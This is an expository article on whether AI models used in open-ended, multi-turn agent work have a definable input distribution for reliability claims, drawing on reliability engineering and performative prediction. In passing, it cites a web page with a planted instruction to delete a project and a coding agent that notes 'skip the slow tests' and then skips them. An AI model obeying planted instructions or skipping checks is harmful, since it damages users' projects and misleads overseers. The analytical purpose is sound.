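# Whether open-ended, multi-turn AI use has a well-defined input distribution

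## What an input distribution is and why reliability claims need one

An input distribution describes every input a system might receive and how probable each one is. Engineers need one to state how often a system fails, because most systems fail on some inputs and work on others, so the failure rate depends on how often each input occurs. The shutdown system of a nuclear reactor receives a narrow range of sensor readings, and engineers who know the plant can estimate how often each kind will occur. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, receives whatever people and other software send it, and in long tasks much of what it reads traces back to its own earlier outputs. A claim such as "this model fails less than once in a million uses" still presupposes a probability distribution over uses, called the deployment distribution. Whether open-ended use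 has such a distribution is unsettled, and the question is partly unclear because people can mean several things by it.

### One task, input by input

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The program sends text to the model, which outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If the output is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

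The text opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, often from the operator (the company that offers the assistant to its users). Bolin's own example is a README diagram, with one command and one complaint from the user. A slightly longer version, with a web page and two more tool calls, goes like this:

| Input | What is new in it | Who or what produced the new part | What the model outputs next |
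|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, descriptions of the tools, a note on permissions and the working folder, the request for a diagram | The operator, the tools' makers, the agent program, the user | A call to open the README |
| 2 | That call and the text of the README | The model; people who worked on the project earlier | A call to fetch a web page on how to write diagrams |
| 3 | That call and the web page | The model; a stranger who wrote the page | A command that inserts a diagram and checks that it displays |
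| 4 | That command and the result of the check | The model; software running on text the model wrote | A message that the diagram is ready |
| 5 | That message and the user's reply that a component is missing | The model; the user, reacting to the model's work | A corrected diagram |

An input is everything the model reads before its next output, so each input contains all the earlier ones. The whole sequence of inputs and outputs is called a trajectory, and everything that supplies inputs, including people and software, is called the environment.

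Only the first input could exist before the model had done anything, and even that input depends partly on the model, because Codex comes with instructions written for the particular model. Later inputs depend on it more. The model's call determined which web page came back, and the check ran on a diagram that the model drew. The user complained because something was missing from the diagram, and would have written a different message, or none, if the diagram had been better. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, so tasks can also run much longer than this one. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter, which in an early version of Codex was a summary that the model had written.

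### What a failure probability is

A probability distribution $D$ over a set of inputs gives each input $x$ a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Sampling, or drawing, from $D$ means picking each input $x$ with probability $D(x)$. For example, rolling a fair die samples from the distribution that gives each face one sixth. Draws are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and no draw affects another, as with repeated rolls of a die. Cards dealt from one pack are not i.i.d., because an ace on the first card leaves fewer aces for the second.

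Now let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on input $x$, under whatever definition of failure the tester has laid down. The failure probability is the average of these chances, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

$$p=\sum_x D(x)\,f(x)$$

Ray and Thakkar (2026) define the reliability of ordinary programs in essentially this way in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. Their example is a small safety monitor that receives whole numbers, small ones far more often than large ones, and has a fault that can appear only when the number is 50 or above. Under their distribution, about 0.6 percent of inputs are that large, so the fault can affect at most that share of runs. If the same program received only numbers above 50, the fault might affect every run.

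With a language model, the same effect can easily be large enough to invalidate a one-in-a-million claim. In an invented example, a coding assistant fails on one in ten million small edits and one in ten thousand large migrations of old code. If migrations make up a thousandth of its tasks, it fails about 0.2 times per million tasks; if they make up a tenth, it fails about 10 times. Any single failure probability reported for this assistant therefore assumes a particular mix of tasks, even if the report doesn't state it.

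People want to know the failure probability because they can use it to estimate how many failures to expect at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected count as the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, as a first approximation for independent queries under fixed conditions. If the probability is one in a million, the expected count over a hundred million queries is a hundred failures. This average requires only that the failure probability stay constant. Independence affects whether the failures are spread over the year or clustered in a short period.

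An input distribution also depends on what counts as one draw. The five inputs of the README task are not independent, since each contains the one before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, deal with this by counting whole tasks. They define reliability as the probability that a model gets through its next $n$ tasks without a failure, when the tasks are i.i.d. draws from an operational profile, the reliability engineering term for the probability distribution over the demands a system meets in use. They defend the i.i.d. assumption for tasks that each start in a fresh session, and state that it fails for agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. Counting each whole trajectory as one draw removes the dependence inside a task, but a trajectory includes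 the model's own outputs, so specifying a distribution over trajectories requires specifying the model too.

### What a clean test record buys

Suppose a tester makes $n$ i.i.d. draws and sees no failures at all. If the failure probability is $p$, each draw passes with chance $1-p$, and all of them pass with chance $(1-p)^n$. (The multiplication is where the i.i.d. assumption does its work.) The tester then looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

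$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The exact form is standard in medicine, where *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut $3/n$ to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. The "95 percent" describes the procedure. If the true failure probability is above the bound, the tester will see no failures less than one time in twenty.

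If 3,000 draws produce no failures, they support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million such draws. A single failure raises the bound to roughly $4.7/n$. A stricter confidence level also requires more draws. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems built from templates. When a model made no errors at an evaluation size of one million, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million, which is the figure the exact formula gives with 0.005 in place of 0.05.

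Mathematics templates are an easy case because experimenters choose the input distribution when they choose the templates. If they report that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fails on 0.0254 percent of the problems from one template, it is clear which problems the percentage covers. No template defines the requests that users send to a coding assistant, so a tester may draw from a different distribution than the one in deployment. The $3/n$ rule still works in that case, but it bounds the failure probability under the tester's distribution. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, therefore reserve the term "statistical testing" for tests whose cases arise with the same probabilities as in actual use. For very rare failures, the test distribution has to match actual use extremely closely.

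The gap between test and use is easy to see with agents. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous abilities, where the agent's success is the bad outcome. Evaluators divide a long harmful task into milestones, place the agent in a prepared state before each one, and record whether it gets past. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, these forty results can support the claim, at 97.5 percent confidence, that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. The claim covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The forty results don't show which case applies, because that depends on the environment.

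Their guarantee also rests on what they call a transport assumption, which the test does not check. The assumption is that at every milestone, and after every possible history, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. One of their examples shows why it isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones if and only if some hidden condition holds, and the condition holds throughout one campaign of attempts in a thousand. Testing each milestone from a fresh campaign would put its chance of success at 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two would give 1 in a million for passing both. The true chance is 1 in 1,000, because whenever the agent passes the first milestone it also passes the second.

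### The sense in which a distribution always exists

On one reading, the question whether language-model inputs have a distribution has a quick answer, which is yes. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, and as Bolin explains, each token is a whole number that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is finite. The context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can handle at once, is finite too. So there are only finitely many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $L$, the count is

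$$1+V+V^2+\dots+V^L$$

and if both $V$ and $L$ are 100,000, to take round figures, this comes to about $10^{500{,}000}$. The number is absurdly large, but a finite set is a finite set, and mathematicians can define probability distributions over it without any special machinery. Strigini and Littlewood relied on the same fact about ordinary software: any variable in a computer can take only finitely many values. Trajectories need slightly more care, because an agent that keeps condensing its own history can outrun the context window. As long as every task ends eventually, though, one could still list the possible trajectories one after another, and distributions exist over a list like that even if the list never ends.

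This proves too much, because even two possible inputs admit infinitely many distributions. One input can have any probability from 0 to 1, and the other takes the remainder. Over all the texts that fit in a context window, one distribution gives every string of tokens the same probability, and samples from it would be almost entirely gibberish. Another gives probability 1 to the single word "hello". A model that always answers "hello" acceptably has a failure probability of zero under that distribution, but nobody would accept this as evidence about its reliability. The dispute is over which of these distributions, if any, describes deployment.

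### Five questions that are easy to run together

"Is there a well-defined input distribution?" can refer to at least five different questions, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. For example, a distribution might change every day but still be well defined on each day. It might also depend on the model but be easy to sample for anyone who can deploy that model to real users.

1. Can anyone write a distribution down? Perhaps not, if nobody can specify what one case is: an assistant that carries notes from each job into the next has no obvious point at which one trajectory stops and another starts.

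2. Do the facts single one out? Counting a coding assistant's use by person, by task or by hour could give three different distributions, and there might be nothing in the world that makes one of them the correct one.

3. Does it stay the same over time? A new version of a popular programming library could change, within a week, both what users ask for and what the fetched web pages contain.

4. Is it independent of the model? A model that drew complete diagrams would never meet the complaint in the fifth input of the README task, so replacing the model would change what there is to read.

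5. Can anyone sample from it before release? Strigini and Littlewood remark that people put a new business system to uses its designers never envisaged, and they can hardly do that before they have the system.

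## How reliability engineering defines use, and where its assumptions stop

Engineers were specifying input distributions for software long before language models, and much of the method comes from John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) divides a program's operation into runs, each of which turns one set of input values into one set of outputs. It treats the inputs as if they were selected at random, with the frequencies in the operational profile. Because any serious program has far too many inputs to list, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines the profile as a list of operations that users can request, each with a probability. No two operations happen in the same run.

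### Systems with a known set of functions

Musa (1999) taught the method with a telephone service called Fone Follower. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they plan to be at different times. The service forwards their calls and faxes to those numbers. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail.

To build a profile, engineers list these operations and count how often each occurs in the logs of a similar product. With invented numbers, 10,000 demands might consist of 1,000 subscribers entering numbers, 4,500 answered calls, 1,500 unanswered calls that go to a pager, 1,000 that go straight to voice mail, and 2,000 faxes. A tester who can make only 500 runs divides them in the same proportions, giving these operations 50, 225, 75, 50 and 100 runs respectively. If testing has to end early to meet the schedule, the most used operations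 will still have had the most tests.

Building an operational profile takes modest effort. According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa put the average at about two person-months for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. They add that the profile has to give the probabilities of combinations of features, because separate frequencies for each feature are not enough. If 45 percent of a hospital's patients are male and 10 percent are pregnant, a test generator that treats the two as independent will make 4.5 percent of its patients pregnant men.

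Fone Follower is an easy case for two reasons. Its list of operations is complete because engineers designed them. Any two answered calls also probably differ little in ways that affect the software, so it hardly matters which ones the tester picks.

A tester could also write a profile of how often a coding assistant uses each of its tools, such as file reads and web fetches. But as Strigini and Littlewood note, probabilities for groups of inputs don't determine the probabilities within each group, and most of what decides whether the assistant succeeds varies within these groups. A web fetch could return a style guide or a page where a stranger has planted an instruction to delete the project. A tester could match the share of web fetches exactly and still get the share of hostile pages wrong by a factor of a thousand.

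### Counting a whole sequence as one demand

Musa's scheme needs adjusting when a system retains information from earlier inputs. A flight control program reads its sensors many times a second, and each reading is close to the last, so successive readings are far from independent. Strigini and Littlewood therefore count the whole flight, or a long stretch of it, as a single input. If a program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, one input is a list of 200 numbers, and the operational profile is a distribution over such lists.

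The tester needs realistic lists of inputs. One source is a recording from a plant run by an older control system. Strigini and Littlewood warn that the recording won't be realistic if the new system behaves differently, because the new system will steer the plant into states that the recording doesn't contain. The same problem arises when a new version's features change how people work. The other source is a simulator that reacts to the new program's commands. Engineers can build one for a missile from the laws of ballistics, but they have no comparable laws for predicting whether a programmer who reads a diagram will complain about it.

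### Use as a Markov chain

Another approach describes use step by step. In the 1990s James Whittaker, Jesse Poore and colleagues built usage models out of Markov chains, in which the system is always in one of a set of states and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, describe the procedure. The modeller decides which states and transitions are possible, takes the transition probabilities from usage data or interviews, and then calculates the operational profile as the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

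Here is a chain with three states for the coding assistant. The numbers are invented.

| Present state | Next: user message | Next: tool result | Next: task over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads a user message | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model reads a tool result | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Task over | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the README task the model read a request, then three tool results (the README, a web page and the result of a check), then a complaint, and the task ended after the correction. The chain gives this pattern a probability of

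$$0.60\times0.85\times0.85\times0.05\times0.10\approx0.002$$

so about one task in 500 has this shape. For the profile, let $u$ and $t$ be the average numbers of user messages and tool results per task. Each task opens with one request, and further inputs arrive at the rates in the table:

$$u=1+0.30u+0.05t,\qquad t=0.60u+0.85t$$

The solution is $u=2$ and $t=8$, so a fifth of the inputs are user messages and four fifths are tool results. If the model fails on one in a million user messages and five in a million tool results, the operator should expect $2\times1+8\times5=42$ failures per million tasks.

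The weak point is the transition probabilities, because they depend on the model being tested. Poore and Trammell use the example of a cruise control system for trucks, with states such as "on and accelerating" and "on and coasting", and say the modeller can ignore which company will supply the device and how it works inside. That is impossible with the coding assistant, because a tool result comes next only if the model asks for one. Suppose a new model finishes sooner, so that after a tool result the chance of another falls to 0.70 and the chance that the task is over rises to 0.25. The same equations give about 1.7 user messages and 3.3 tool results per task. The expected number of failures drops from 42 to about 18 per million tasks because the new model receives fewer inputs, although it is no more reliable on either kind.

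The chain also leaves out relevant history. It assigns a 5 percent chance to a user message after any tool result, but the programmer in the example wrote because a component was missing. Poore and Trammell's remedy is to split states, which here would give "tool result, diagram complete" and "tool result, component missing", and they concede that this increases the number of states. If inputs come in 100 kinds and a state has to record the last five, there are ten billion states. In the limit, each state is the entire text that the model reads. Such a state contains everything relevant to the model's next output, but almost every state would occur at most once in any log, so nobody could estimate the transition probabilities by counting.

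### Conditions on a record of past operation

Suppose a company has run its coding assistant for a year without a recorded failure and wants to apply the $3/n$ rule. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers in roughly this position, after assessors told them that many developers just want to "put in the numbers". The rule assumes a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with two possible outcomes, in which the probability of failure is fixed and no trial affects another. They list what an engineer has to establish before applying the rule, and the table checks the README agent against those conditions.

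| Condition | The README agent |
|---|---|
| No trial affects another | False for single inputs, since each contains the earlier ones; possible for whole tasks if nothing carries over |
| The software starts from a defined state every time | An empty conversation is easy to arrange, but the project folder keeps what earlier tasks left there |
| The program is deterministic and effectively stateless | The agent program resends the text at every step, so the model needs no hidden memory, but its outputs usually involve random choices |
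| The probability of failure is constant | False once the operator changes the model or its instructions |
| Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones | Hard to show, since users, projects and web pages all change |
| The record contains every failure, including those that another fault hides | The user noticed a missing component, but might not notice an arrow that points the wrong way |
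| No unnoticed outside factor affects the results | Hard to rule out when the agent depends on other people's software and websites |

Random outputs are the least serious of these problems, because the failure probability already averages over $f(x)$, the chance that the model fails on a given input $x$. If the tasks are i.i.d. draws and the random choices in one task are independent of those in the next, the outcomes still form a Bernoulli process.

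The condition on future inputs is a more serious problem. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future inputs have identical distributions, and explain why with an example of software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then routinely fails at its critical function. The supplier's records contain no such episodes because nobody counts maintenance as use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, however long its clean record. For an AI agent, the equivalent could be a sentence on a web page that the model treats as an instruction.

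In their example of an outside factor, a developer had assured the assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

They are strict about the starting state, to the point of seeming pedantic. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random number generator. Because something survives from the previous run, they conclude that the mathematics doesn't apply, at least at first sight. Leftover random bits seem unlikely to make failures cluster, but what the README agent leaves behind might, because the next task in the same project may begin by reading it.

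### HIP-LLM and the fresh session

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues carry this tradition over to language models in a framework called HIP-LLM. Let $\pi$ be the operational profile over tasks, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the model succeeds on task $x$ and 0 if it fails. Reliability over the next $n$ tasks is

$$R(n,\pi)=\Pr\big(I(x_1)=1,\dots,I(x_n)=1\big),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_n \text{ i.i.d. from } \pi$$

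If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of completing $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A model that fails on one task in a million therefore has a 37 percent chance of completing a million tasks without a failure.

The framework sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science in Python. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the chance of success in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, $\Omega_{ij}$ that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and $W_i$ the domain's share of all tasks. The overall chance of success $s$ is a weighted average of weighted averages:

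$$s=\sum_i W_i\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij},\qquad R(n,\pi)=s^n$$

The method estimates each $\theta_{ij}$ from test results and prior beliefs, which the user can state as ranges. Results in one subdomain also shift the estimates for others in the same domain, on the assumption that subdomains such as Python and C++ require shared skills. Results in one domain, such as coding, don't affect the estimates for another, such as law.

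Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of one reading set correctly and 55 percent of the other. Its overall success rate would be 87 percent if the harder set made up a tenth of use, and 59 percent if it made up nine tenths. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 percent, the same change would lower the rate only from 89 to 85 percent. In their main results, the researchers weight each set by its number of questions. They call this weighting a stand-in and don't recommend it for real deployments, so HIP-LLM takes a profile as given and doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

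The formula $s^n$ also assumes that each task's subdomain is chosen independently, but real users don't choose tasks that way. Suppose half the users bring only tasks on which the model succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the other half bring only tasks on which it succeeds 55 percent of the time. The average is 72.5 percent, so the formula gives a 4 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The true chance for a randomly chosen user is about 18 percent, because users in the first half get ten successes in a row about 35 percent of the time. Strigini and Littlewood explain that when failures cluster in operation, calculations that assume independence are too pessimistic about long runs without failure. Clustering during testing is more dangerous because it makes estimates of the failure probability too optimistic.

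In HIP-LLM, a task may include several related prompts with one goal. The assumption that tasks are independent depends on starting each one in a fresh session, as the experimenters did with each test question.

They also tested a model without clearing its memory, asking it 300 yes-or-no questions in one continuous session until it carried about 200 kilobytes of earlier text. To represent this effect in their calculations, they raised the success rate on these questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and then 0.945, and found that the final estimates changed smoothly. This is weak evidence that dependence is harmless, because the calculations still treated the tasks as independent. The questions also came from a fixed set, so the model's answers could affect what it read next only by staying in the conversation.

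They leave long-context and agentic work outside the model. They suggest that future work treat a multi-turn interaction as the unit and add hidden states that change over time and determine the chance of failure.

### Whether a larger unit restores independence

A natural reply is that the unit is too small. If inputs depend on each other, an analyst can count tasks instead, and if tasks depend on each other, the analyst can count sessions or accounts. Reliability engineering allows this. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, presents a definition from Musa's courses in which reliability is the probability of working without failure for a specified time or number of "natural units", and the engineer has some freedom to define those units.

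Counting tasks, sessions or accounts instead of single inputs reduces the sample size. Suppose the company's clean year contains ten million inputs, with ten inputs per task, five tasks per session and twenty sessions per account. The same year then contains one million tasks, 200,000 sessions or 10,000 accounts.

| Unit | Number in the record | 95 percent bound on the share of units with a failure | What can still connect two units |
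|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10,000,000 | 0.3 in a million | Each input contains earlier ones |
| Task | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | Earlier tasks in the same conversation |
| Session | 200,000 | 15 in a million | Saved notes and the project folder |
| Account | 10,000 | 300 in a million | Projects that colleagues share |
| Whole deployment | 1 | 95 percent | Nothing else is in the record |

The bounds concern different events, since an account counts as failing if any of its 100 tasks fails, but they can be compared because the share of tasks that fail can't be larger than the share of accounts with a failure. The two shares are equal if every account with a failure fails on all its tasks. So a company that assumes nothing about dependence within accounts can claim only that at most 300 tasks per million fail, a bound a hundred times weaker than the one for independent tasks. To claim a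 bound of one in a million, the company would need three million accounts without a failure, or 300 million tasks.

That worst case is usually much too pessimistic. Survey statisticians often count $m$ related cases as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases in the same group. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 tasks from one account count as about 50 independent ones. But the company can't estimate the correlation between failures from a record with no failures, so it would have to argue from its knowledge of the system that dependence is weak.

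Telephone engineers can make an argument of this kind. Strigini and Littlewood explain that calls to a telephone switch are not strictly independent trials, because every call changes the switch's records and one call can prompt another. But the details of one call seem unlikely to affect whether the next one fails, and most effects fade quickly. Engineers can also inspect the design to confirm that the switch overwrites a call's data when the call ends. Strigini and Littlewood caution that testers often make such assumptions without noticing.

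A coding agent's memory is harder to dismiss as a source of dependence between tasks. Suppose the agent writes "skip the slow tests" in a project's notes and rereads the line at the start of each of the next fifty tasks. It will probably skip the tests in all of them, and any failures this causes will be clustered. Starting a new chat doesn't remove the dependence if the notes are in the project folder. Counting by account doesn't remove it either if several colleagues' agents work in the same folder. Even counting by company leaves some dependence, because many companies use the same public code and web pages, so it can extend across a whole deployment. Each larger unit removes one connection and leaves a weaker or rarer one, but even a rare connection may matter for a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

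At the extreme, a whole run of the system counts as one trial. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about a hundred million failure-free hours on record for an operating system. They argue that the only plausible trial runs from start-up to shutdown, so everything the system receives in between is one input. Such an input will almost certainly never occur again, and they see no practical way to show that future inputs will have the same distribution. If one clean deployment of the coding assistant counts as one trial, then with 95 percent confidence, the chance that a deployment contains a failure is at most 95 percent, as shown in the last row of the table.

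A tester could instead make test runs independent by running every task in a fresh copy of a project, with no notes from earlier work. Strigini and Littlewood point out that the starting states must also be typical of those that arise in continuous use, and that producing such states takes a lot of work. Tests on clean projects measure the failure probability only for clean projects. The tester could copy real project folders, including their untidy notes, but if the previous model worked in those folders, they contain what it left behind, and the new model would have left something different.

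## Building a distribution from a model and its environment

Probability theory can describe exactly how a model's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. If we know the probability of each possible output from the model and each possible reply from the environment, we can calculate the probability of every trajectory. Without the model's output probabilities, we can calculate only the probability of the first input.

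### Alternating factors

Let $o_1$ be the first input, $a_1$ the model's output, and $o_2$ the text that the environment adds next, such as a user's message or a tool result. The model's second input is then the whole text $o_1a_1o_2$. Write $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the probability that the model outputs $a$ after reading $h$, and $\mu(o\mid h,a)$ for the probability that the environment then adds $o$. A trajectory with $T$ outputs has probability

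$$P(o_1a_1\cdots o_Ta_T)=\mu(o_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid o_1)\,\mu(o_2\mid o_1,a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid o_1a_1o_2)\cdots\pi(a_T\mid o_1a_1\cdots o_T)$$

In the README task, the first factor is the chance of that particular setup and request. The second is the chance that the model asks to open the README, the third is the chance that the file contains that text, and so on. The formula repeatedly applies the basic rule that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Each factor can depend on everything that came before, so the turns don't have to be independent. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes the interaction of any agent and environment in this way, because what each does next depends on their shared past.

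The model's factors are much easier to obtain than the environment's. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods, writes the probability of a whole response as the product of its tokens' probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can therefore calculate $\pi$. To calculate $\mu$, they would need to know how likely a particular programmer is to complain about a missing component, and it is disputed whether such probabilities exist as facts.

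### Trajectories without a fixed end

For any fixed number of turns, a tester needs only the product. But a tester may want to know whether an agent with no time limit will ever delete the project, and no finite stretch of good behaviour can rule that out.

Suppose that for each step there is a rule that turns any history into a probability distribution for the next item. Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949 that exactly one distribution over infinite trajectories agrees with the product of these step-by-step probabilities at every finite length. The rules can depend on the entire past, and the items can be of any kind. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) explains the theorem and describes a computer-checked proof.

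The proof starts from events that depend on only the first few steps, since the product already gives these a probability. Extending this to infinite trajectories would fail if a series of ever narrower events all had probabilities above 0.01 but no single trajectory belonged to every event. Marion's sketch rules this out. Each event's probability is an average over the possible first steps, and an average can't be larger than everything it averages, so some first step must leave all the probabilities at or above 0.01. Repeating the argument gives a second step, a third, and so on, and these steps form a trajectory that belongs to every event.

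The theorem lets a tester calculate the probability of events such as an agent ever failing. If an agent that never stops has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the project at each step, it will eventually delete the project with probability 1. If the chance starts at one in a million and halves with each step, the probability that the agent ever deletes the project is at most two in a million.

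The theorem takes the rules for both sides as given. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing outputs. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) states that each policy has a unique probability measure, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that each pair of agent and environment has one. Neither gives a measure for an environment alone.

### The same users with two different models

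Suppose users open with the same requests whichever model they get. Model A responds with a clarifying question 40 percent of the time and model B 5 percent of the time. Otherwise the model attempts the task. Users send a short reply 90 percent of the time after a question and 20 percent of the time after an attempt.

| First exchange | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then short reply | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
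| Question, then longer reply | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| Attempt, then short reply | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Attempt, then longer reply | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 |
| All short replies | 0.48 | 0.235 |

So 48 percent of second inputs end in a short reply for A and 23.5 percent for B, although the users have the same habits in both columns. For a model that asks a question with probability $q$, the share is $0.2+0.7q$, which ranges from 20 to 90 percent. The environment determines this formula, but the share is undefined until a model is specified. An analyst could average over all the models now in use, but that average would change with their market shares.

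The short replies also differ in what they respond to. Three quarters of A's answer a question, compared with about a fifth of B's. A "yes" that answers "Should the diagram include the database?" is a different input from a "thanks" after a finished diagram, because an input includes the whole conversation so far. A tester who took A's conversations and adjusted only the share of short messages to match B's would still have the wrong inputs for B.

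### How a deployment changes what people ask

The example assumes that both models receive the same opening requests. In practice they probably wouldn't, because people who keep getting bad diagrams from an assistant will stop asking it for diagrams. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical framework for effects like this. They had simpler models in mind, such as one a bank uses to predict which borrowers will default. If the bank charges high interest to applicants it predicts are risky, the interest makes them more likely to default.

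Their central device is the distribution map, a function that takes a model's parameters $\theta$ and returns the distribution $D(\theta)$ that results from deploying it. Performative risk is the average loss $\ell$ of a model on the distribution that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, the expected loss is an ordinary failure probability, except that both the inputs and the chance of failing on each one depend on the model.

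Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the performative risk of a new model into its risk on the present distribution and the change in risk caused by the shift to its own distribution. For instance, suppose that model B fails on 10 in a million second inputs that end in a short reply and on 1 in a million others. B would fail 5.3 times per million on the mix that A brings about and 3.1 times per million on its own mix, so the shift lowers the rate by 2.2. They call improvement on the present distribution "learning" and improvement through a shift "steering". Steering can make a reliability figure misleading. If an assistant is so unhelpful with large code migrations that people stop requesting them, its failure rate will fall even though it hasn't become better at anything.

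A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the distribution that the stable model produces. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A visible feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the real chance is $\tfrac12+mX+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The loss is the squared error. Take $m=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The stable model has $\theta=0.25$. When $X$ is 1, it predicts a 75 percent chance of heads, which is the real chance. The optimal model has $\theta\approx0.33$ and predicts 83 percent when the real chance is only 77 percent. Its loss is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

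An operator with a stable model could test every alternative on its current logs and find nothing better, even though a better model exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Some distribution maps have no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model's prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining on the latest data then produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This is a problem for someone who wants to stop retraining, but it gives no reason to doubt that the input distribution exists, because every model still has a definite distribution.

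### Environments that remember earlier models

A distribution map has no memory. Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly that deploying the same model at two different times must bring about the same distribution. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this requirement. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes both the new model and the previous distribution:

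$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

In one of their examples, several groups of people hear about new models at different speeds, so at any moment some are reacting to the current model and others to older ones. In another, the population moves a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the way towards its eventual response in each round:

$$d_t=(1-\delta)\,d_{t-1}+\delta\,D(\theta_t)$$

The assistant in the earlier example fails on one in ten million small edits and one in ten thousand large migrations. Suppose that migrations were a thousandth of tasks under the old model and will eventually be a tenth under the new one, as people discover that it can do them. If $\delta$ is 0.25 per month, migrations make up 2.6 percent of tasks after one month, 5.8 percent after three and 9.7 percent after a year. The overall failure rates at those times are 2.7, 5.9 and 9.8 per million. Although the model does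 not change, an accurate measurement after one month would understate the eventual rate by almost a factor of four.

The distribution settles here, but Brown and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying one model can instead make the population alternate between two distributions. For example, an assistant might slow down when it is popular, so that users with urgent work leave and then return once it speeds up. Brown and colleagues also show that the distribution will settle if the influence of the previous distribution shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. It then approaches a fixed point that depends only on the model.

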